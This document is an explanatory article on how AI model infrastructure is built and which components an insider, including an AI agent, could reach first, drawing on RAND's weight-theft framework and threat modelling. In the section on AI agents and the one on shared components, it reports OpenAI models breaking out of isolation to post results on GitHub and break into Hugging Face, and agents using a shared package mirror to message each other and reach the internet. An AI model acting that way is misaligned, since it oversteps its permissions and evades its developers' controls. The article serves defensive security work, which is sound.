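# Which parts of AI model infrastructure an insider attacker would reach first

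## How a model is trained and served, component by component

Companies that develop large AI models train and run them on clusters of hundreds or thousands of networked machines, most of them fitted with graphics processors (GPUs). A cluster also includes storage and the administrative software that lets many people and programs share the hardware. Training produces the model weights, which are the learned numbers that make up a model, and anyone who copies the weights can run the model. Serving means loading the weights into memory and using them to answer requests. An insider is a person or program that starts with access the organisation granted, such as an engineer, a contractor, an automated job or, more recently, an AI agent. What an insider reaches first depends on how the parts of the cluster connect, which is easiest to see by following one change to a model on its way to a customer.

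AI companies publish only parts of their infrastructure layouts, so tracing an insider's route means combining several reports. The most complete is the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) from Poolside, a developer of coding models, which covers the path from shared code to customer traffic. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, gives more precise information about storage, as does OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) about permissions, though the architecture it describes is now over two years old. The most candid accounts come from developers that release at least some of their weights, since they lose less by describing where they keep them. Closed developers may organize their infrastructure differently.

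### From a laptop to the job queue

Suppose a researcher edits training code on her laptop. The laptop holds a copy of the code, a login session and often access tokens for other tools. The session came from the identity provider, the service that checks staff logins and issues proof of identity that other systems accept. OpenAI used Microsoft's Azure Entra ID for this in 2024.

Each system she then contacts makes two checks. Authentication establishes who or what is making a request, and authorisation determines whether that identity is allowed to make it, so a system can refuse a request even when the login is genuine. Under the principle of least privilege, each identity should have only the permissions its work requires.

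She commits her change to the code repository, which stores the code and its history. Poolside uses a single repository for research and production, keeps the configuration of every run there too, and puts a successful experiment into production by flipping a configuration flag. This is fast, but it also means that anyone with permission to change the repository can influence what the company trains and sells.

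A build system picks up the commit, tests it and packages it. Most of the package is other people's code. Google's *Secure AI Development Primer* points out that developers rarely write training code from scratch, and that a model needs its software framework (PyTorch, for example) both during training and when it runs. Many organisations therefore keep a package mirror, an internal copy of public software libraries, so that cluster machines don't have to fetch them from the internet. The build system needs its own credentials to publish packages and change infrastructure. OpenAI restricted who could create or trigger its infrastructure pipelines because a pipeline could expose the secrets available to the build service.

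The finished package is usually a container, a program bundled with the libraries and settings it needs and isolated from other programs on the same machine. This isolation is weaker than that between separate computers because ordinary containers share the host's operating-system kernel. Many companies use Kubernetes to run containers across a cluster. A user submits a description of what should run and how much hardware it needs, and Kubernetes finds suitable machines, starts the containers and replaces those that fail. It places containers in small groups called pods and divides the cluster into named areas called namespaces. Requests to change any of this go through its API server, which is part of the control plane, the software that schedules jobs, assigns permissions and configures the cluster's machines.

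Before a full run, the researcher may try her change in a notebook, an interactive session in which she types code and sees the result at once. If the notebook runs on the cluster, it runs with cluster permissions, and nobody reviews the code first. She then submits the full run as a job, which the scheduler queues until enough GPUs are free. *K2-Horizon* describes using Slurm, a scheduler common in scientific computing, on a fleet shared with other workloads. Poolside runs Kubernetes with its own scheduler and launches every job through one control plane, whether the job needs a single debugging machine or roughly 10,000 accelerators.

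AI agents use the same entry point. At Poolside, they design and run experiments, monitor runs and debug failures. They can also read the full history of the company's research through the control plane and code base.

### Why a job does not run under its author's name

A training job runs under a workload identity, an account that belongs to the job or service rather than to the person who started it. Training can last for weeks, so a job running under the researcher's personal account might fail when her session expired or she left the company. It would also have all her permissions, including those unrelated to training, and the logs would record her actions and the program's under the same account.

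In Kubernetes this is a service account. Kubernetes' *Service Accounts*, the project's own documentation, sets out the mechanism:

1. An administrator creates the account in a namespace and attaches a role to it, which lists permitted actions such as reading a certain kind of record.
2. The job's description names the account. If it names none, Kubernetes assigns the namespace's default account, which starts with almost no permissions.
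3. Kubernetes places a token for the account inside the pod. Since version 1.22 this token has been short-lived and renews itself; earlier versions supplied a permanent one.
4. When the job calls the API server, the server authenticates it: it checks the token's signature and dates, whether the pod it refers to still exists, and whether the token was meant for this recipient.
5. The server then looks up the account's role and authorises or refuses the request.

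If an administrator has set up a cloud provider to trust the same identity, the provider can let the job use storage or machines. A secret or token that gives such access to a cloud account is called a cloud credential. Other services accept only an API key, a secret string that lets its holder call the service. Companies keep these keys in a secrets manager, which releases each key only to the people and workloads on its access list.

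The job that runs a researcher's code therefore has different permissions from the researcher, and may well have more. She may not be allowed to open a storage area herself but still be able to write the code for a job that can open it.

### Where the weights are during training

Once the scheduler starts the job, the GPU machines load training data from dataset storage. Google notes that this storage is usually close to the processors for speed, and recommends giving each job access only to the data it needs.

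The weights are now in GPU memory, unencrypted, so a program can use them without a decryption key. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* has about 375 billion parameters. The master copy uses four bytes for each, or roughly 1.5 terabytes in total, while a single GPU has 141 gigabytes of memory. The training software therefore splits the model across all the GPUs in the run, and each holds a small share.

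Checkpoint storage holds all the pieces of a complete model. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training so that a run can resume after a fault. *K2-Horizon*'s developers saved one about every 250 steps, deleted most of the older ones, and usually kept one every 5,000 steps for evaluation. Pre-training the largest model took 450,000 steps, which would leave about 90 lasting copies. A scheduled job also uploads completed checkpoints from the cluster's file system to Amazon S3, a cloud storage service. This job is an insider by the definition above because it must be able to read finished checkpoints and write to an outside store.

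Checkpoint storage practices vary. Google describes checkpoints as generally temporary, with only the latest kept. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), an operational study of a 504-GPU cluster, traces them from GPU to a network file system, while Poolside writes them mainly to S3. Storage services commonly encrypt their disks but decrypt the contents for any identity with read permission, so disk encryption gives little protection against an insider who has that permission.

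While the job runs, it reports its progress to an experiment tracker, a database of settings, error curves and results. Even if the tracker holds no weights, it can record where they are stored, along with much of the research know-how. Poolside's records, for example, link every checkpoint, evaluation and deployment to the run that produced it, and researchers across the company can look them up.

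Later in training, the weights reach more machines. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training software adjusts it according to the results. The attempts run on inference servers, which load a model and generate its output, so these servers constantly need updated weights. Poolside sends the weights directly from GPU to GPU every two optimiser steps, to a group of inference GPUs two to three times as large as the training group, where each running copy of the model has the full weights. These transfers bypass storage, so a log of storage downloads would miss the most frequent transfers of the weights. Automatic evaluations also load unfinished checkpoints onto inference servers.

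Poolside runs the code that its model writes during these attempts in short-lived containers, several thousand at a time. OpenAI requires stronger isolation for any research workload that executes model-generated code and for software that a model's output could compromise, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

### From the registry to the customer

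When training ends, someone picks a checkpoint, usually the last, and moves it to the model registry, a catalogue of versions ready for use. According to Google, which calls the registry a model hub, the format changes on the way, because a checkpoint typically contains only the weights and needs matching model code to run, while the deployment package also describes the model's architecture. That makes the registry copy the most convenient one to steal.

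Inference servers download the package and load it into GPU memory. The API gateway receives each customer's request, checks the API key, enforces the customer's rate limit and passes the request to an inference server with spare capacity. The answer goes back the same way. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) distinguishes the API server, which handles the text of the request, from the inference server. Both have access to customer data, but only the inference server receives weights.

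The same post outlines a way to reduce the number of places where the weights are readable. The weights stay encrypted until they reach a small loader program on an isolated virtual machine. A key server releases the decryption key only after that machine has proved cryptographically that it is running reviewed code. Anthropic presented this as research in progress and noted that not all AI accelerators fully supported the technique. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* describes a similar design, in which the operator of the host machine can run the service without being able to read the model. In a conventional deployment, according to Cohere's *Security Model*, the infrastructure provider can read anything in the host's memory. In both cases, the weights have to be readable where the computation happens.

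### The component inventory

Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, sort AI systems into models, data, software infrastructure, run-time environments and hardware. That scheme suits a survey of technical flaws, but it has no separate category for identity providers and secrets managers, which matter a great deal to an insider. The inventory below is organized by what each component holds.

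| Component | What it does | Readable weights | Keys and credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | Staff write code and sign in | Not normally | Login session, personal tokens |
| Identity provider | Authenticates staff | No | Keys that sign login sessions |
| Code repository | Stores code and run settings | No | None by design; staff sometimes commit them by mistake |
| Build system | Tests and packages code | No | Credentials to publish packages and alter infrastructure |
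| Package mirror | Supplies outside libraries | No | Upload credentials |
| Notebook | Runs code interactively | If the user loads a model | User's tokens or a workload identity |
| Control plane | Configures machines, assigns permissions | No, but it can start jobs that read them | Power to issue workload tokens |
| Job scheduler | Queues jobs and places them on machines | No | Accounts under which jobs run |
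| Secrets manager | Stores and releases secrets | No | API keys, passwords, sometimes decryption keys |
| Training GPU machines | Compute the weights | Yes, in pieces | Each job's workload token |
| Dataset storage | Holds training data | No | Readers need a storage credential |
| Checkpoint storage | Holds saved copies of the weights | Yes, many complete versions | Readers need a storage credential |
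| Experiment tracker | Records settings and results | No, but often their location | API keys of the jobs that report to it |
| Code sandboxes | Run model-written code | No | Ideally none |
| Model registry | Holds versions ready to serve | Yes, unless encrypted | Download and publishing credentials |
| Inference servers | Generate answers | Yes, complete | Registry credential, sometimes a decryption key |
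| API gateway | Checks and routes customer requests | No | Data for checking customers' API keys; credentials for internal services |

### Training clusters and serving clusters

Training code changes constantly, and the people who change it need to run it immediately on large shared storage. OpenAI described the "diverse and rapidly evolving nature of workloads" as the particular challenge of securing research infrastructure, and said that it sometimes had to allow exceptions to its rules and compensate with other controls. The users may also belong to different projects. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes training a model on a shared production system, where an unrelated workload needed the entire machine for about two weeks and training continued only at night and at weekends.

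A serving cluster can control programs and logins much more strictly than a research cluster. It runs a fixed release, so an unfamiliar program on an inference server is suspicious, though it wouldn't be on a research machine, and most staff don't need to log in. But a serving cluster has to accept requests from outside users, whereas a research cluster can refuse most outside connections. OpenAI's research cluster blocked all outbound network traffic except to listed destinations.

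Kubernetes can run both training and inference jobs, with different additions for each. *Evaluating Kubernetes Performance for GenAI Inference* (2026) pairs a tool that queues batch jobs with another that routes each request to the best-placed inference server. Some operators run training and inference in the same clusters. *Kant* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheduler from the Chinese manufacturer ZTE that does this and is already in use at several data centres. For reinforcement learning, Poolside keeps its training and inference GPUs in physically separate pools joined by a fast network. It uses a single inference library for experiments, evaluations and paying customers.

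Training and serving tend to be separate, but defenders cannot assume that they are. At Poolside, for example, the weights move between the two sides every two steps. A trust zone is a group of components that accept one another's requests under the same rules. Whether training and serving form separate trust zones depends on which identities and connections cross between them.

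## Who counts as an insider

Researchers, suppliers' technicians and scheduled jobs all hold identities that give access to both training and serving. Authentication and authorisation do not reveal the holder's employer or motive, so the cluster's controls cannot use those facts. This is the main reason to define an insider by granted access rather than by employment or motive.

Official definitions of an insider are broad. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), covers any person who "has or had authorized access to or knowledge of" an organisation's resources, and its examples include custodians and repair staff. The *insider threat* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers harm done "wittingly or unwittingly", whatever the person's motive. Under this definition, an engineer who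 mails a sensitive file to the wrong address is an insider threat, and so is one who knows the rules and ignores them.

The words "had" and "knowledge" in CISA's definition also bring in former staff. This is too broad for an attack on a cluster, because an engineer whose accounts the company has closed must start from outside like anyone else, even though she knows the layout. The definition is about right for research know-how, which she still remembers after she leaves.

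### What each kind of insider starts with

A malicious employee starts with a laptop, a login session, the permissions of the job and knowledge of where things are and who approves what. He has passed the company's hiring checks, its login and the authorisation check on every system he uses for work. The hiring checks are the weakest of these because they happen only once. CISA notes that many malicious insiders want to "get even" over a missed promotion or lack of recognition, and such a grievance may begin years after the interview.

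Someone who takes a bribe or gives in to a threat has the same account and has passed the same checks, but an outside party now supplies the money and the plan, and perhaps technical skill the employee lacks. The outsider does not need to recruit anyone senior. Criminals bribed overseas support agents of Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, to steal customer data. SecurityInfoWatch's *Why CISA’s New Insider Threat Guidance Is a Call to Action* puts the cost of that breach at $400 million.

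Contractors and vendors usually start with less access, through an account limited to one task or system. But another company hired and screened them, and may manage their laptops too, so the developer relies on checks it did not carry out. CISA distinguishes a contractor who acts harmfully from a flaw in a supplier's systems that exposes its customers. Such a flaw does not count as an insider, although an attacker might use it to take over the supplier's account.

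An outsider who steals a staff account is not strictly an insider, because the organisation granted access to the account's owner and not to the thief. But as soon as the thief logs in, he has the owner's reach, meaning everything an identity can read, change or run with the permissions it has or can obtain. RAND, an American research organisation, argues in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that measures against insiders also reduce the risk from attackers who masquerade as them. It makes sense to count the thief as an insider when working out what an account can reach, and as an outsider when judging personnel measures, which do not apply to him. He also lacks the owner's knowledge of the systems, and the owner may notice unusual activity and report it.

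Cloud and data-centre operators have access below the level of the developer's software, through administrative rights over the host machines or physical access to them. They have passed their own employer's checks and the data centre's entry controls, but the developer's identity provider may have no record of them. RAND points out that any service with access to the room can give an attacker the same physical access, including maintenance and cleaning, and cites attackers who posed as overnight janitors at a London bank to try to steal hundreds of millions of pounds.

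### RAND's model of weight theft

Later work on protecting weights usually starts from the RAND report. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 staff at leading AI companies and two specialists in insider threats. They sorted attackers into five classes, called operational capacities (OC), by the resources behind a single operation.

| Class | People and time | Budget | Access and infrastructure at the start |
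|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | None |
| OC2, professional opportunists | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with far fewer resources | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access; for an insider, significant access |
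| OC4, leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people, a year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, state resources |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access developed over decades |

Against these classes RAND set 38 attack vectors, each a way of getting closer to the weights. They fall into nine categories:

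- running unauthorised code
- compromising existing credentials
- undermining the access control system
- bypassing the main security system
- attacks specific to AI
- unusual access to data or networks, such as wiretaps
- unauthorised physical access
- supply chain attacks
- human intelligence, which covers bribery, extortion and the planting of job candidates

RAND required evidence for each attack vector on its list, usually a documented attack on a real system. It also accepted vectors that most of the experts who commented considered new but likely, and a few that several experts vouched for without public evidence.

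The experts then scored how feasible each vector is for each class. Scores run from 1, a chance of success of up to 20 per cent, to 5, a chance of more than 80 per cent, in steps of 20 percentage points. In RAND's example, an amateur has less than a 20 per cent chance of exploiting an existing flaw in a model's machine-learning software, while the most capable state has more than an 80 per cent chance.

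Experts scored the vectors over several rounds. They gave first estimates, corrected tentative figures that RAND sent back, and could argue in person at workshops. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and some offered ranges or remarks instead of numbers. RAND therefore calls the result a "center of mass" of opinion rather than a mathematical average. It excluded opinions that contradicted documented attacks.

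The experts assumed that the victim was an average technology company at the lowest of RAND's five security levels, with multifactor login, access logs and a policy of least privilege but no programme against insider threats. If an attack vector exists to defeat a particular defence, they assumed that the victim had that defence. They counted an attack as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if more steps remained. The estimate is for 2024 and takes into account the attacker's willingness to accept the cost and risk.

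Any single attempt against a developer with better security than this should have a lower chance of success than its score. Each score covers only one operation, so repeated attempts raise the overall chance of success. If five independent attempts each have a 20 per cent chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 67 per cent.

### Where insiders fit in the model

In RAND's scheme, insiders are both the attackers in OC3 and, in the human intelligence category, the people whom other attackers recruit or threaten. RAND's experts gave bribery and extortion a score of 1 for the two lowest classes, 4 for OC3 and OC4, and 5 for OC5. Because each class includes the capabilities of those below it, a state operation can have an insider's access as well as its own capabilities. An employee paid by a foreign intelligence service therefore belongs with OC4 or OC5, even if he could do little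 alone.

RAND itself says that its human intelligence category is much too narrow to cover insider risk. An employee may know of a less secure copy of the weights, come across credentials that a colleague left exposed, or have a reason to be in the server room, and RAND lists each of these under a different heading. Only two of the 38 vectors score 4 or more for OC2, but 13 do for OC3, and those 13 span six of the nine categories. The only two that score 5 for OC3 are social engineering (deceiving staff into giving access) and expanding illegitimate access, which includes privilege escalation (gaining permissions that nobody granted to the identity).

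The OC3 column, however, is a poor measure of insiders because RAND put criminal hackers and disgruntled employees in one class. It grouped them because robust defence against either costs about the same, though it conceded that the measures only partly overlap. Each score also describes whichever member of the class is most capable of the attack. OC3 gets a 4 for finding and exploiting individual zero-days (software flaws unknown to the vendor), which is plausible for ten professional hackers with a million dollars but hardly for an aggrieved data engineer. It gets a 3 for direct physical access, which can't be right for a technician who already has badge access.

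The grouping also means that RAND's second security level leaves insiders out of its threat model, although the report calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A company could therefore meet the whole benchmark without having an insider threat programme.

The experts broadly agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. They agreed much less on the scores for human intelligence, physical access and supply chains, where insiders matter most, than on the scores for ordinary digital attacks. The evidence that insiders are a serious risk is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular score.

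In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended the framework from weights to the techniques and design knowledge behind them. They kept the five classes and added six vectors, for a total of 44. The new vectors include former employees and elicitation, which means drawing information out of someone in conversation. Their 20 workshop participants named human intelligence as the highest-priority threat and rated attacks through former employees as feasible even for amateurs. The ratings are coarser than in 2024 because each expert answered yes or no, and the researchers converted the totals to a five-point scale.

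The study also clears up an ambiguity in the word "authorised". A researcher who is authorised to read a document is an insider because she has that access, but passing the document to a competitor is unauthorised and makes her an attacker.

### Are AI agents insiders?

An AI agent is a program in which a model selects the next action, such as reading a file, running code or calling another service. Developers now run agents inside their own networks with their own credentials. Under the access definition, these agents are insiders. So is the scheduled job that uploads checkpoints, although people don't usually treat it as an insider threat. That job does the same thing every time, so a change in its behavior is easy to notice. An agent seems more like an employee, because the model's output determines at run time which permissions the agent uses and for what.

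*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes that internal models and the staff who use them often have access to training infrastructure, safety evaluations, weights, security controls and private code. It adds that agents meant to automate research will need more access, and that the pace of such research could strain human oversight. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, published in July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude already writes over 80 per cent of the company's internal code, while OpenAI increased the share of its computing power that goes to writing internal AI code a hundredfold in six months.

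Transformer also describes an incident that would count as an insider case if a person had caused it. OpenAI told an unreleased model to keep its benchmark results private, but the model hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. OpenAI disclosed this the day before it reported that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. At least one regulatory text already applies the insider label to models. Delaney and colleagues point out that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to protect against insider threats, including theft of a model's weights or sabotage by the model itself.

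Others apply the term only to people. CISA's definition refers to "any person". The agency revised its insider threat guide in September 2026, but Infosecurity Magazine reports that the new material on AI concerns its use to manipulate or deceive. SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* quotes Rex Booth, security chief at SailPoint, arguing that the category should now include machine accounts and AI agents. SailPoint sells identity management software, so it has an interest in a broad definition. But Booth is right that when someone or something uses valid credentials, it is very hard to tell malice from a mistake or a hijacked account.

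The better argument against calling a model an insider is that its motives and the remedies differ from those for a human. Delaney and colleagues treat AI misbehaviour and insider threats as separate problems, and judge each by means, motive and opportunity. Evidence of a human insider's motive comes from vetting and records of past security violations, while evidence of a model's motive comes from tests that tempt it to misbehave, logs of past misbehaviour and study of its internal workings. A model has no salary or missed promotion to resent, and Transformer considers misbehaviour more likely to arise as a side effect of a model trying too hard to carry out its instructions.

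A company cannot dismiss or prosecute a model, but it has options that no employer has with staff. After the GitHub incident, OpenAI withdrew the model, logged its misbehaviour, improved the safeguards and put it back to work. A company can also run the same model through the same test thousands of times. But copies of a model share its faults, so a failure in one agent may recur in all of them, whereas one engineer's dishonesty is little evidence that others are dishonest.

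The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Delaney and colleagues ask for much the same evidence of opportunity whether the suspect is an employee or an agent, namely permissions and monitoring, but their two lists for motive have almost nothing in common. An agent therefore counts as an insider for the purpose of assessing what it can reach and how far an attack could spread from it. The comparison with an employee fails for vetting, deterrence and discipline, so a company that relied on its personnel programme to manage agents would manage them badly.

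Agents can also give their users access beyond the users' own permissions. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with broad access to the code base might show restricted material to a user who lacks permission to see it. Transformer raises the possibility that a malicious employee could hijack a well-behaved model and have it hand over its own weights. In both cases the person and the agent have different permissions, just as a researcher and her training job do, so a threat model that lists them as one entry will understate what the person can reach.

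### Starting access by role

Developers rarely publish access lists by role, and practice varies, so the table below is an illustration. It assumes a company that has the components in the inventory above and gives each role roughly the access its work requires.

| Insider | Account and device | Starting access | Normally outside its permissions | Checks already passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Staff account, company laptop | Code repository, notebooks, experiment tracker, job submission; often the checkpoints of her own project | Control-plane administration, production inference servers | Hiring checks, staff login, admission to the project |
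| Data engineer | Staff account; writes code for jobs with their own workload identities | Dataset storage, data-processing jobs, API keys for outside data suppliers | Checkpoint storage, model registry | Hiring checks, staff login, approval for restricted datasets |
| Platform administrator | Staff account and a separate administrator account | Control plane, job scheduler, machine settings, other identities' permissions | Direct reading of weights, though he can start a job that reads them | Hiring checks, stricter login, approval for the administrator role |
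| Support contractor | Contractor account, sometimes on the employer's laptop | Support tickets, customer records, some service logs | Code repository, training cluster, all copies of the weights | The employer's hiring checks, the contract, contractor login |
| AI agent | Workload identity or tokens borrowed from its user; no device of its own | Code repository, code sandbox, experiment tracker, job submission, any tool its operators connect | Whatever its operators withhold; ideally the secrets manager, checkpoint storage and open internet access | Tests of the model before internal use, approval of its tools, token check on each request; no hiring checks |

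## How a threat model divides a cluster into trust zones

How far an insider gets depends on his starting access and on where the cluster checks him again. Security teams find those places with a threat model, a structured description of a system and what could go wrong in it. Microsoft's *Evaluate application threats with threat modeling* organises the work around four questions: what are you building, what can go wrong, what are you going to do about it, and did you do a good enough job? The answers to the first two are enough to divide a cluster into trust zones.

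Threat modeling suits a single application better than a whole cluster. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* advises teams to model only the system they are building and to split anything they cannot cover in a session of about two hours. A cluster needs many sessions, and someone has to combine the resulting diagrams into one map because an insider can use the connections between the parts.

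### Components, flows and boundaries

The team first lists the components and what in them is worth protecting. It then draws a data-flow diagram, a simplified picture of what moves between components. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling* gives the usual symbols. A circle is a process (a running program), such as a training job. Two parallel lines are a data store, such as checkpoint storage. A rectangle is an interactor, a person or outside service at the edge of the system, such as a researcher. Arrows show data flows, and a dotted line marks a trust boundary.

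Microsoft's design-review guidance recommends labelling each arrow in a data-flow diagram with the type of data and the transfer protocol. For insider analysis, the label should also give the identity used to move the data, since a researcher and her training job have different permissions.

Next, the team marks the boundaries where trust changes. At each boundary, the receiver should stop accepting requests merely because of where they come from. A boundary can lie between the internet and a private network, or between two virtual machines, two containers or two programs on one computer. OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes security guidance, describes trust levels as the access rights an application grants to outside entities, so the team should look at permissions to find these boundaries.

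Microsoft's *Visualize risk* records the result in a table with one row for each flow and a column showing whether it crosses a boundary. The table below does the same for the main steps in a model's path from laptop to customer, assuming a company with the components in the inventory above.

| Flow | What moves | Do the rules change? |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop to code repository | Code, staff login session | Yes. One person controls the laptop, and many people run the code |
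| Code repository to build system | Accepted code, run settings | Usually no. The build system runs what the repository has accepted |
| Public library site to package mirror | Software written elsewhere | Yes |
| Laptop or notebook to job scheduler | Job description, name of a workload identity | Yes. A person's request becomes a program with its own permissions |
| Job scheduler to GPU machines | Instructions to start containers | In one direction. The machines obey the scheduler, which should check what they send back |
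| GPU machine to GPU machine in one run | Pieces of the model | No |
| Training job to checkpoint storage | Weights, workload token | Yes. Storage decides by identity |
| Checkpoint storage to model registry | Weights, often with model code | Yes. An experiment becomes a product |
| Model registry to inference server | Deployment package | Usually no |
| Customer to API gateway | Request, API key | Yes |

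When the same access rules cover two components, access to one is in effect access to both. The inference servers used in reinforcement learning belong in the same trust zone as the training job, even if the company uses the same software to serve customers, because they receive new weights directly from the training GPUs every few steps.

### Asking what could go wrong

At each boundary, the team asks what an attacker could fake, alter, disclose or misuse. STRIDE, a common checklist for this step, is named after the initials of six kinds of threat. Shostack (2007), in *STRIDE chart*, paired each threat with the security property it breaks. The examples in the last column apply his definitions to a cluster.

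| Threat | Property it breaks | Meaning | Example in a cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | Impersonating someone or something | One job presents another job's token |
| Tampering | Integrity | Modifying data or code | An engineer changes a library that every job installs |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | Denying an action | Five people use one administrator account, and each denies a change |
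| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Exposing information to someone not authorised to see it | A job copies a checkpoint to a storage area open to all staff |
| Denial of service | Availability | Degrading a service or making it unavailable | A job fills the storage that other runs need |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | Gaining capabilities without authorisation | A notebook user becomes a cluster administrator |

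Shostack, who then helped Microsoft's product teams with threat modelling, wrote that the company got much better results after it replaced brainstorming with a more structured approach. Teams can check each element of the diagram for all six threats, which stops them from considering only the attacks they already know.

STRIDE is weaker against insiders. Each of its six threats violates a security property, but an insider who uses his permissions as granted may violate none of those properties for most of an attack. When a researcher reads a checkpoint she has permission to read, the storage service has worked correctly. Disclosure in Shostack's sense begins only when she passes the weights to someone else, and by then they may be outside the system the diagram covers. The team therefore needs to ask separately how someone could misuse this access even if every check worked.

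For example, an insider could attack the boundary between a training job and checkpoint storage in several ways. Another job could impersonate the training job. Someone could alter a saved checkpoint so that the next run resumes from a corrupted copy, or disclose a checkpoint by moving it to a more open storage area. A researcher could also use a genuine login and token to have her job read storage she isn't allowed to open herself.

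Microsoft warns that STRIDE can miss design flaws and does not replace thinking like an attacker. It recommends writing down the design's assumptions and asking what happens if they fail. Its examples include the assumptions that open-source dependencies contain no malicious code, that cloud services are inherently trustworthy, and that all authenticated users have benign intent, which is the first assumption an insider threat model drops.

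### The seven zones

Grouping components that follow the same rules gives about seven zones, though there is no standard number. A small company may combine several of these, and a large one may split research into separate zones by project.

| Zone | Components | Who or what enters | What it trusts | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff devices | Laptops | Employees, contractors, agents using a person's tokens | Whoever holds the open session, and the software on the device | Proposed code, the user's own jobs and files |
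| Code and build | Code repository, build system, package mirror | Staff and agents who submit code, automated build jobs | Accepted code, and outside libraries once copied | Programs that the other zones run later |
| Research jobs | Notebooks, training GPU machines, code sandboxes, experiment tracker | Researchers, scheduled jobs, agents | Submitted code, installed packages, other machines in the same run | Weights in training, experiment records, whatever the job's identity may write |
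| Data and checkpoint storage | Dataset storage, checkpoint storage | Jobs, and staff with a storage permission | Any identity with permission, whatever code it runs | Little directly, but its contents shape later models |
| Serving | Model registry, inference servers, API gateway | Customers through the gateway, release staff, deployment jobs | Packages in the registry | Answers to customers, and which model they get |
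| Control plane, identity and secrets | Identity provider, control plane, job scheduler, secrets manager | Platform administrators, infrastructure pipelines, every job that needs a token | Valid login sessions, administrators' changes | Permissions and settings in every zone the company runs |
| Outside suppliers | Cloud and data-centre operators, public library and model sites, data vendors | The suppliers' own staff and customers | Whatever the supplier decides | Host machines, and libraries, data and models before the company copies them |

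Trust between zones is often one-way. For example, GPU machines must accept commands from the control plane, which doesn't need to accept commands from them. The control plane, identity and secrets zone normally holds no weights, but it can grant access to all of them. Ranking zones only by the data they hold would put this zone far too low, below checkpoint storage, which holds many complete models but can't grant access to anything.

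This threat model groups the registry with serving because someone has to choose a checkpoint and release it, and the company can check that decision. The registry could also be grouped with the other storage. If any research job can write to the registry, the boundary between research and serving is not enforced.

Code sandboxes are the hardest to assign to a zone because they run model-written code inside the research zone, and that code should have much less access than an ordinary training job. A careful map shows them as a smaller zone within the research zone. A contractor's laptop is also hard to place, because the supplier may manage the device while the developer controls the account. The developer should treat anything that comes from that laptop as external, even when the login is valid.

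In the storage zone, model weights trained on restricted data need at least the protection the data had. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the American non-profit MITRE, argues that once a model has been trained on sensitive information, the organisation must treat the model as sensitive too, because someone might extract that information by querying it. The framework refers to the Bell-LaPadula model, a classic rule that sensitive information should not flow to a less secure environment. If a company guards its dataset storage closely but lets every project read the checkpoints, insiders without access to the data might still extract some of it from a checkpoint.

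### Why a zone is not a network segment

Two systems are in the same trust zone if one credential opens both, even if they are in different network segments (groups of machines that can reach one another over the network). The segments shown on a company's network diagrams therefore may not match its trust zones.

Suppose research checkpoints and released models are stored on separate networks with a firewall between them. A job that publishes finished models is allowed to connect to both storage areas, and its cloud credential can read and write in each. The firewall still blocks other jobs, but anyone who can run code under the publishing job's identity can use the two areas as if they were one.

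Two programs on the same machine can also belong to different zones if they have separate identities and strong enough isolation. Microsoft's guidance on application threats gives another example: a boundary between two subscriptions on Azure, its cloud service. A subscription is an administrative container with its own resources and permissions, so this boundary can matter even if machines in the two subscriptions share a network.

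The map therefore depends partly on whose credential the team is considering. Storage and serving may be separate zones for a researcher but a single zone for the publishing job or a platform administrator. The simplest way to show this is to draw the zones for ordinary identities and list every identity that spans more than one. Network segmentation is still a useful control because a stolen credential is little use to someone who can't reach the system that accepts it.

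### Components that cross the lines

The package mirror is in the code and build zone, but every research job reads from it and it fetches libraries from outside. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 describes such an arrangement. In OpenAI's research environment, each training or evaluation run had isolated containers, some intended to have no internet access, and got software through an internal mirror. Many of these workloads shared a credential for the mirror by design. AI agents used the mirror to exchange messages and later to reach the internet.

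The agents could leave messages for one another without exploiting a software flaw because their shared credential already let them write files. The shared credential also meant that the mirror could not distinguish jobs by account, which is a repudiation problem. OpenAI had wanted its network controls to prevent such poor attribution.

A shared service belongs in the trust zone of the least trusted identity that can write to it. Its outgoing connections also count as connections of every job that uses it, because a flaw in the service could give any of those jobs the same route. By these rules, OpenAI's mirror belonged in the same zone as the research jobs, and a job "without internet access" always had a possible path to the internet. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new research workloads in July. It next plans to isolate, restrict or replace the supporting services that high-risk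 workloads can still reach.

A training job that runs unreviewed code poses a different problem. Storage checks the job's identity, which is genuine, but a researcher may have just finished the code on her laptop. The code then runs with the research zone's permissions, although it has only had the quality control of the staff-device zone.

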